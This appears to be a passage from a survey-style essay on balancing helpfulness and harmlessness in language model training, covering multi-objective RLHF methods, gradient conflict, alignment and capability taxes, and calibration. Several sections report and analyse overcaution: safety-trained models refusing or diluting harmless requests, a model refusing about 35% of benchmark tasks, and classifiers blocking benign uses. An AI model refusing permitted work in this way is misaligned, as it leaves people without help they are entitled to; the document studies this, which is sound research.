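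The differences may be small. With 8,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so detecting a 1-point loss would require using several seeds and comparing the models on the same pairs.

The last step is to test cause and effect on features instead of whole neurons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose score can be traced to a small number of features, which would separate different uses of the same neuron. Researchers could switch off the features that matter for both aims and compare the result with switching off other features that weaken the model equally. If the shared features carry information such as "this request is dangerous", removing them should worsen performance on both aims. If the aims compete, removing a feature that supports one should improve performance on the other. This should be measured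 on tests where the model already scores above chance, because general damage can't raise those scores.

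## How joint training makes the aims compete

Even with a good reward model for each aim, an assistant can get worse at one aim during training while improving at another. Whether this happens depends on how the training combines the rewards and on which answers the model already tends to give.

### Adding the rewards together

The simplest method gives each aim its own reward model and maximises a weighted sum:

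w₁ × average helpfulness reward + w₂ × average harmlessness reward − β × KL(new model, starting model),

where the weights add up to 1. Turning several rewards into one number in this way is a form of scalarization. Each pair of weights needs its own training run, and the resulting models trace an approximate Pareto frontier.

Training with fixed weights can miss part of the frontier. Suppose training could produce three models that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. All three are on the frontier, because none matches or beats another on both scores. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. If the balanced model scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. In general, maximising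 a weighted sum can reach only the parts of the frontier that bulge outwards.

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, that can reach the whole frontier. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the (4, 4) model's largest weighted shortfall is 3 and each specialist's is 5, so the balanced model ranks higher. But taking a maximum creates sharp corners, which make gradient training harder. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a different approach, which changes the weights during training to reach points that fixed weights miss.

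This limit may matter less for language models than elsewhere, because they sample their answers at random. A model that copied one specialist half the time and the other specialist the rest would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). If training could produce any mixture of answers, the frontier would have no inward dents for a weighted sum to miss, so any dents that remain come from limits on what training can find.

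Weighting the aims equally also doesn't guarantee them equal influence. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) points out that adding the rewards for different aims before this step discards information. Suppose there are two aims and a model gives two answers, the first of which satisfies neither aim. If the second answer satisfies one aim, the summed rewards are 0 and 1. If it satisfies both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO converts either pair to −1 and +1, so satisfying both aims earns no more than satisfying one. GDPO normalises each reward before adding, which gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. On a tool-use task, this change improved both correctness and formatting.

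### Setting a limit on harm

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can decide how much harm to allow. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice it maximises

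reward − λ × cost,

and raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum, so Safe RLHF mostly automates the search for a good weight. It is designed to find one point on the frontier, the most helpful model within the limit, and a different limit gives a different point.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model that answered many dangerous requests. After three rounds of training, with new red-teaming prompts in the second and third, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model much more helpful than the original. In a comparison after one round, Safe RLHF did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains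 than Safe RLHF. A weight between those tested might still have done as well.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a model with so little safety training is much easier to improve on both aims. The method also limits only the average cost, so nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each can offset a seriously harmful one with a cost of 8, giving an average of −0.1.

Later methods have tightened the constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a pessimistic estimate of the cost and then test the model on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2. The 95% upper bound is about 0.13 with 100 test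 prompts, so the model fails, and about −0.04 with 400, so it passes. The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so a model that passes may still cause harm that the cost model misses.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

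### Training without a reward model, and averaging models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the difference in reward between two replies equals β times the difference in their log-ratios, where a reply's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. DPO can therefore adjust the probabilities directly until they imply the rewards that best explain people's choices.

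Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several aims. Their method, MODPO, aims for probabilities that satisfy

β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B) = w₁ × (A's lead in helpfulness) + w₂ × (A's lead in harmlessness).

Suppose reply A is 2 points more helpful than reply B but 3 points less harmless. With equal weights, the weighted difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training shifts probability towards B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so training favours A. MODPO learns one aim from preference pairs and takes the other from an existing reward model, which enters the loss as a margin. In theory it has the same optima as weighted-sum RLHF, so it misses the same parts of the frontier. It still needs one run per set of weights, but Zhou and colleagues found that it used about a third as much computation as weighted-sum RLHF.

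Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoided the repeated runs by training one specialist per reward from the same starting model, then averaging the specialists' weights in different proportions. With two rewards, two training runs therefore give a range of models. The method assumes that an averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores, and that the averaged models are on the frontier.

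The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. Its helpfulness is −(x² + 4y²), which is highest at (0, 0), and its harmlessness is −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²), which is highest at (1, 1). Each specialist scores 0 on its own aim and −5 on the other, an average of −2.5. Averaging their weights gives (0.5, 0.5), which scores better, at −1.25 on both aims. But training on both aims equally gives (0.8, 0.2), which scores −0.8 on both. Averaging does worse because each aim depends more on a different weight.

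Rame and colleagues found that averaging came close to weighted-sum training on two summarisation tasks with LLaMA-7B, doing slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other. Those tasks combined rewards for qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. None of their language experiments set helpfulness against refusal, where the specialists would differ far more.

| Method | Points it can reach | Training runs |
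|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Parts of the frontier that bulge outwards | One per set of weights |
| Safe RLHF | The most helpful point within the harm limit, if some λ selects it | One per limit |
| MODPO | The same as a weighted sum | One per set of weights |
| Rewarded soups | Averages of the specialists, which may lie inside the frontier | One per aim |

Newer methods are meant to choose points on the frontier more deliberately. *SURF* (2026), for example, adjusts the weight on each aim from run to run so that the resulting models spread evenly along the frontier. Other methods examine each aim's separate effect on the model's parameters.

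### When gradients conflict

An aim's gradient is the direction in weight space that raises its reward fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two aims, a small step of size η along g₂ changes the first aim's reward by about η(g₁ · g₂). When the cosine between the gradients is negative, which researchers call gradient conflict, training on either aim alone worsens the other, at least at first.

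Joint training can improve both aims even when their gradients partly oppose each other, as with opposed directions in activations. Suppose the harmlessness gradient has length 1 and its cosine with the helpfulness gradient is −0.3. If the helpfulness gradient also has length 1, a step that weights each gradient by 0.5 raises harmlessness at a rate of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the helpfulness gradient has length 5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and harmlessness falls. That fall comes as much from the difference in the gradients' lengths as from the angle between them.

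In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the cosine depends on the data when a customer fine-tunes safety-trained models on another task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text. They mixed different proportions of harmful requests and answers into the customer's data, then compared the gradient from this data with the gradient from a separate set of safety examples.

| Harmful share of the user's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
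|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

With no harmful data, the two gradients were almost perpendicular, so learning a new task did not in itself work against safety. The conflict appeared when harmful examples were added and grew with their share. This is expected, because those examples teach the model to answer requests that the safety examples teach it to refuse. But the benign tasks were ordinary classification and maths, so a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients can't establish that *helpfulness* and safety are separable. Training on helpful answers to borderline requests would be a better test.

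When the cosine is negative, SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety. It also trains the model to match the original model's output probabilities on the safety examples. With 25% harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful test prompts, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the sentiment task was almost the same.

### Choosing a step that helps both aims

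The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) is designed to find a step that improves every aim, using the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 5, MGDA puts 91% of the weight on harmlessness, and both aims then rise at a rate of 0.78. It stops when no small step can improve all the aims. But equal progress isn't always useful, since one aim may be nearly met while another is still far from it.

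*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO to correct this. In its main version, GAPO divides each gradient by its length before applying MGDA. In the same example, harmlessness then rises at a rate of 0.35 and helpfulness at 1.75, so the aim with the larger gradient gains more.

Researchers trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared several methods on the dataset's test prompts. The scores come from the reward and cost models used in training.

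| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The specialists differ greatly, yet GAPO improved both aims. Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness, probably because the starting model was already close to the harm limit and λ fell quickly. A developer who wanted further gains in harmlessness would have to lower the limit.

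On HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts, GAPO outscored the model trained only on helpfulness, with helpfulness scores of 12.56 and 9.44 respectively. Neither model had trained on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where both aims apply to the same risky prompts, the helpfulness-only model scored higher for helpfulness. This suggests that much of the conflict is confined to risky requests, although all the scores depend on one pair of trained scoring models. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o, GAPO was competitive with each single-aim model on that model's own aim.

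Li and colleagues also tried a version of GAPO that lets users weight the aims. It did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were fairly balanced and slightly worse when one aim had 80% of the weight. Both methods beat rewarded soups, which averages models, along the whole frontier. Averaging seems to work poorly when one model refuses most prompts and the other answers them, even though it worked for two styles of summary.

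*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO. Its method, RACO, calculates a DPO gradient for each aim and adds the gradients together, weighted as the user chose. It then adds a correction that favours whichever aim would gain least. Without a limit, the correction can override the user's weights, for example by giving most of its own weight to an aim that the user weighted at only 0.2. RACO therefore caps each aim's share of the correction at the weight the user gave that aim.

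Chen and colleagues first tested RACO on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and brevity as the aims. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected if quality and length were unrelated. With 80% of the weight on quality, RACO and two other methods all improved the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, but only RACO also improved their brevity. On BeaverTails, RACO generally gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness across four small Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, chose the RACO-trained models' answers in 53–77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and in 47–71% when the weights were equal.

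RACO's convergence proof helps explain its gain by showing that RACO can settle only at points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero. Training on a plain weighted sum could in principle stop at the same points. If RACO reaches better ones, the difference comes from the path training takes, and the plain method's worse tradeoff was not inherent in the aims.

### The covariance law

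Comparing gradients in large models takes a lot of computation. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derived a test that needs only the rewards of sampled answers.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, r(y) the reward for one aim, and s(y) the combined score that training maximises. One step of training with a KL penalty multiplies each probability by e^(η·s(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a small step, the new probability is approximately

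p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − average s)].

Answers with above-average scores become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying by r(y) and adding over all answers gives the change in the aim's average reward:

change ≈ η × average of r(y)(s(y) − average s) = η × Cov(r, s).

To first order, joint training improves an aim only if that aim's reward covaries positively with the combined score, meaning that answers with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that aim.

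Suppose a model has two answers to a maths problem, a long correct one and a short wrong one, and gives the wrong one 30% of the time. The accuracy reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Training puts a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, so the combined scores are 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. The covariance is

0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.042.

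The law predicts that a step of size 1 will lower the average accuracy reward from 0.70 to 0.658. The exact calculation multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.2, which raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.344 and lowers accuracy to 0.656. After ten such steps, accuracy falls to 0.24.

The result changes if the model can also give a short *correct* answer, which has a combined score of 1. If it gives that answer only 10% of the time and divides the rest between the other two answers as before, the covariance is still negative (−0.023). Above about 26%, the covariance is positive and accuracy rises, even though the aims and their weights are the same. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same training because one often gives the answer that satisfies both aims and the other seldom does. Since that answer has the highest score, training also makes it more common, so an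 early fall in accuracy could reverse.

For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ × Var(r₁) + w₂ × Cov(r₁, r₂).

When an aim's reward hardly varies between answers, the other reward can easily outweigh it. If its variance is 0.01 and its covariance with the other reward is −0.02, equal weights give a weighted sum of −0.005, and the aim declines. It needs more than two thirds of the weight to improve. Lu and Jiang prove that the law also holds for methods such as GRPO, which clip large updates, as long as the clipping removes little of the gradient.

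### Nine algorithms on the same task

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives, including a weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, a smoothed Tchebycheff method, changing weights, and MGDA. In the main experiment, they trained small models to solve maths problems, using separate rewards for a correct answer, clear steps, and an answer shorter than the average so far in training.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine algorithms improved clarity and brevity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn the task. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum improved some objectives at the expense of others. The ninth algorithm failed again, and the other seven improved all three objectives. The rewards were identical for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

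Size doesn't explain it either. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% in Ministral-8B as their answers shortened, while Qwen3-8B improved from 31% to 80%. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model gives the best answer too little probability. Calculating the other quantities in their theory would take too much computation for real models, so this remains a hypothesis.

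"Interference" in these experiments means a fall from an objective's peak while another objective improves. Under the weighted sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 2% accuracy, peaked at about 50% and finished at 36%, so it was still much better at maths after joint training than before. The peak is also the highest of many noisy test scores, which exaggerates any fall. Lu and Jiang therefore trained the same model on accuracy alone. It peaked at 59% and finished at 54%, so most of the larger fall under the weighted sum came from training on the objectives together.

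Shorter answers may be one cause of the conflict. Answers averaged 505 tokens after training on accuracy alone and 113 after training on all three rewards, which probably left too little room for reasoning. The brevity reward also becomes stricter as answers shorten, because answers have to be shorter than an average that is itself falling. A reward for staying under a fixed, generous length might have avoided much of the conflict.

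Neither gradient conflict nor the covariance law predicted the fall in accuracy. The cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive in all three models where Lu and Jiang measured them, and accuracy covaried negatively with the combined score on almost none of the training prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute the covariance law's failure to the fact that it covers only a single step. But a long decline is made up of single steps, so something else must also contribute. The law treats the answers to each prompt as if they could change independently, whereas real training changes weights that all prompts share. They also measured covariance on training prompts but accuracy on test prompts.

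The law did better on a test of following instructions. The "helpfulness" reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and it finished 0.04 below its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1, while instruction-following gained 0.19. However, this reward only counted words, up to 150, and another reward favoured short answers, so the two were bound to conflict. The experiment therefore provides evidence about length, but little evidence about helpfulness in the 2021 sense.

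Lu and Jiang's safety experiment can't supply the missing evidence. It also measured helpfulness by counting words, and harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language. The model scored 0.999 on harmlessness both before and after training, so it had almost no room to improve. The classifier would also miss a polite answer to a dangerous request.

### Raising a weight before an aim declines

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a training method called COVER. It tracks the covariance between each objective's reward and the size of the update each answer receives. When the running average of an objective's covariance drops below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

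On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell 20 points from its peak under the weighted sum but only 4 under COVER, which finished at 65%. The gain was smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%, but the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight. COVER had traded some brevity for accuracy, which is a different point on the frontier and isn't evidence that the frontier moved.

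COVER also couldn't stop a sudden collapse. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to summarise news articles, one reward measured how much of a reference summary the model's summary covered, and another penalised words that the reference didn't contain. Under the weighted sum, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, but coverage still ended at 0.05. Most of the loss had happened before the weight was large enough to matter.

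## Measuring what alignment costs in capability and usefulness

In several of Lu and Jiang's models, maths accuracy fell while performance on other objectives improved. Researchers call a loss like this an alignment tax, or a safety tax if safety training causes it. They also use these terms for a different problem, in which a safer model refuses harmless requests or answers them badly. The two problems need separate tests, because a model can get worse at maths without refusing anything, or refuse half of all chemistry questions without losing any chemistry knowledge.

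### Lost ability and lost usefulness

A *capability tax* is a loss of skill at tasks such as reasoning and coding. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning through a difference in scores:

change = score after safety training − score before it.

If the change is negative, its size is the tax; otherwise, there is no tax. Some definitions assume there is always a tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

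In *Safety Tax*, for example, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its average score on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3%, a capability tax of 7.1 points.

A *usefulness tax* is a drop in how well a model serves harmless requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 such requests and gives 1 point for a full answer, 0.5 for one diluted with warnings or missing details, and 0 for a refusal. These numbers are invented:

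| | Full answers | Diluted answers | Refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 960 | 20 | 20 | 97% |
| After safety training | 820 | 100 | 80 | 87% |

Alignment lowers usefulness by 10 points. Refusals account for 6 of those points and diluted answers for 4, so a benchmark that counted only refusals would miss two fifths of the loss.

An ordinary capability benchmark can mix the two taxes. For example, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

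How an evaluator counts refusals can affect a model's score more than the alignment tax does. If a model refuses 35% of tasks and solves 80% of the rest, it scores 52% when refusals count as failures and 80% when they are left out. Neither score measures its ability on the whole test, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit of 87% on that ability.

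### Early measurements

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested whether aligning language models with a prompt, without retraining them, made them less capable. The prompt, placed before each request, contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant and ran to about 4,600 words. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt usually made small models worse at language and coding tasks, presumably because it confused them. Large models did about as well with it as without it, even at writing Python functions.

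Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has learned. The prompt also contained no examples of refusing dangerous requests, although the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The result is therefore evidence that a large model can adopt the manner of an assistant with almost no loss of capability, but it is little evidence of how much a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

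The InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that its models had become worse on some public benchmarks after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that a broader 2024 study of RLHF by Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. They compared several remedies, and averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best, though a slight loss remained.

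Averaging works without any new data or further training. If a blend of the two models keeps most of the reward and recovers most of the lost ability, then RLHF moved the weights further than it needed to, at least in some directions, and part of the alignment tax came from where training stopped.

### Safety training on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found much larger losses in reasoning models. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every reply has the same kind of short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample of SafeChain, the replies reason at length before answering. They then tested the models on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and more maths problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked the models 1,000 questions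 from BeaverTails and had a moderation model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

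Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers by 44 percentage points, and safety training then lowered reasoning scores. Safety training with DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when a developer trains reasoning first and safety second, but their data suggest other explanations. DirectRefusal gives the model 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then stopping, and a model that learned to do this on every question would fail at maths regardless of how it handled harmful requests. Measuring how long the model thinks about maths problems before and after safety training would test this. Shorter reasoning may not fully explain the loss, though, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment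 by another Zhang and colleagues in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better tradeoff.

Results for two more reasoning models, built from the same Qwen model as s1.1-32B, are also evidence that making a model safer does not always reduce its capability by the same amount. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Starting model | DirectRefusal: GPQA | DirectRefusal: harmful answers | SafeChain: GPQA | SafeChain: harmful answers |
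|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −23.2 | −59.6 | −7.1 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −15.2 | −44.4 | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| LIMO-32B | −14.6 | −28.3 | −8.1 | +1.0 |

After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, so added safety can't explain the loss. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, which is two questions if the test was the usual 198-question version of GPQA. SafeChain's replies came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. If they are right, part of the capability loss depends on the source of the safety data.

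The harmfulness score may also penalize useful answers. One question that Huang and colleagues treat as malicious asks what the F-word is in Spanish, which a language learner or translator might well want to know. s1.1-32B worked out the right word, and the moderation labels mark its answer as offensive. A model that refused would score as safer, but it might only be less helpful by the 2021 definition. Some of the safety gains in these tables may therefore reflect a loss of usefulness.

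### The cost in calibration

A model can keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to how likely it is to be right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured this with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, then answers 40 with 50% confidence and gets half right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

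They compared pretrained models with the official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 |
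| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, with an average change very close to zero, so measuring accuracy alone would show no alignment tax. But calibration error grew at least fivefold in every model. The models had become far more confident without becoming more accurate on average. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

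This overconfidence is directly relevant to honesty, since the 2021 definition includes calibration. But confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its predictions, and an assistant that assigns 95% probability to one answer could still tell the user it isn't sure. The result also doesn't show which aim causes the overconfidence, because Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all training after pretraining, including training for helpfulness, safety and format. RLHF can amplify a slight preference whichever aim the reward serves, so overconfidence may be due more to the method than to any of the three aims.

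Hu and colleagues blended the weights of models from before and after instruction tuning in different proportions. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.5% before tuning and 50.7% after it. A blend with 90% of the weight on the tuned model scored 51.0% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to 0.07. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best blend beat the tuned model by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Choosing the best blend on the same test exaggerates such gains, but an even split also worked well across benchmarks. The official models were therefore not on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and calibration.

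Blending the tuned model with the pretrained model didn't remove every tradeoff. As the tuned model's share grew, the Gemma models followed instructions better and toxicity fell, but calibration on MMLU-Pro got worse. A developer who used blending to restore calibration could therefore lose some harmlessness, so a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness should score all three at every blend ratio.

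### Why safer models refuse more harmless requests

Refusals of safe and unsafe prompts often rise and fall together, as they did in Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment. A simple model of refusal explains why.

Suppose an assistant gives each request a danger score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a higher mean, and the distance between the means is the *separation*.

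| Assistant | Separation | Threshold | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Permissive | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| More discerning | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

The cautious, moderate and permissive assistants differ only in their threshold for refusing, and across them safety and over-refusal are perfectly correlated. The discerning assistant is as safe as the cautious one and refuses no more harmless requests than the permissive one. So the correlation across real models depends on which models the researcher compares. It will be strong if the models differ mostly in caution and weak if they differ mostly in how well they recognise danger.

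A tester can recover the separation from the two refusal rates:

separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the moderate assistant, z(0.84) − z(0.16) is 1 − (−1), or 2. If safety training raises both refusal rates but leaves the separation at 2, the model has become more cautious without getting better at telling requests apart.

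### Refusals in recent system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Recent cards contain several cases where safety and usefulness both improved or both stayed high, and one clear case where they traded off.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Handled more safely than by GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals and needless caveats |
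| Claude Opus 5 | High rate of harmless replies | Among the lowest over-refusal of recent models |
| Claude Sonnet 5, on coding requests related to cybersecurity | Refused much more reliably than by Sonnet 4.6 | More refusals than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safer than Gemini 3.0 Pro | Unjustified refusals stayed low |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its result a Pareto improvement. Changing a threshold can't produce one, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The model must have become better at judging requests or at giving partial answers. OpenAI tested it without the outside safeguards used in its products, so those safeguards can't explain the gain. Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports one for an older model, based on automated tests.

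Cybersecurity is harder, since the same code can defend a system or attack it. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's results in this area as mixed, and a lower threshold would produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

Some of the loss of usefulness comes from separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. It expects the classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses, though with fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch. For Fable 5.1's predecessors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on ordinary policy, wellbeing and bias prompts. So when a classifier blocks a user's biology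 question, the model itself may have answered it.

The companies use different prompts and graders, so these cards can't be used to calculate a correlation across companies. Each new model also differs from the last in size, data and training as well as in safety methods. Still, the cards are good evidence that greater safety doesn't generally require refusing more harmless requests. They don't show whether this is also true in dangerous subjects such as cybersecurity.

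### What a sound measurement needs

Any fine-tuning can cause forgetting, so a sound comparison includes a control copy of the model trained on ordinary data, with the same number of examples and training steps and the same learning rate. If the original model scores 63% on reasoning, the control 58% and the safety-trained copy 56%, the safety-trained copy has lost 7 points, but only 2 of them are specific to safety training. Huang and colleagues' comparison has no such control. For DirectRefusal, the control data should also copy the format, with a short fixed thought and a short reply to each ordinary question, because otherwise the comparison couldn't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to stop thinking.

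Measuring a small alignment tax requires several training runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, which would hide a 2-point tax. With eight seeds for each copy, the standard error falls to 1 point. The benchmark also has to be large enough. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 10-point loss after SafeChain training corresponds to three questions.

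A single point for each method also isn't enough to compare how much capability they sacrifice for safety, because methods stop at different levels of safety. DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average reasoning score by 31 points and SafeChain lowered it by 7, but DirectRefusal also made the model much safer. One way to compare them is to imagine randomly sending each prompt to either the original model or the DirectRefusal model. An even split would give about 31% harmful answers, the same as SafeChain, and an average reasoning score of 48%. SafeChain's 56% is clearly better at that level of safety. A full curve, made by varying the amount of safety training or blending weights, would allow this comparison at every level.

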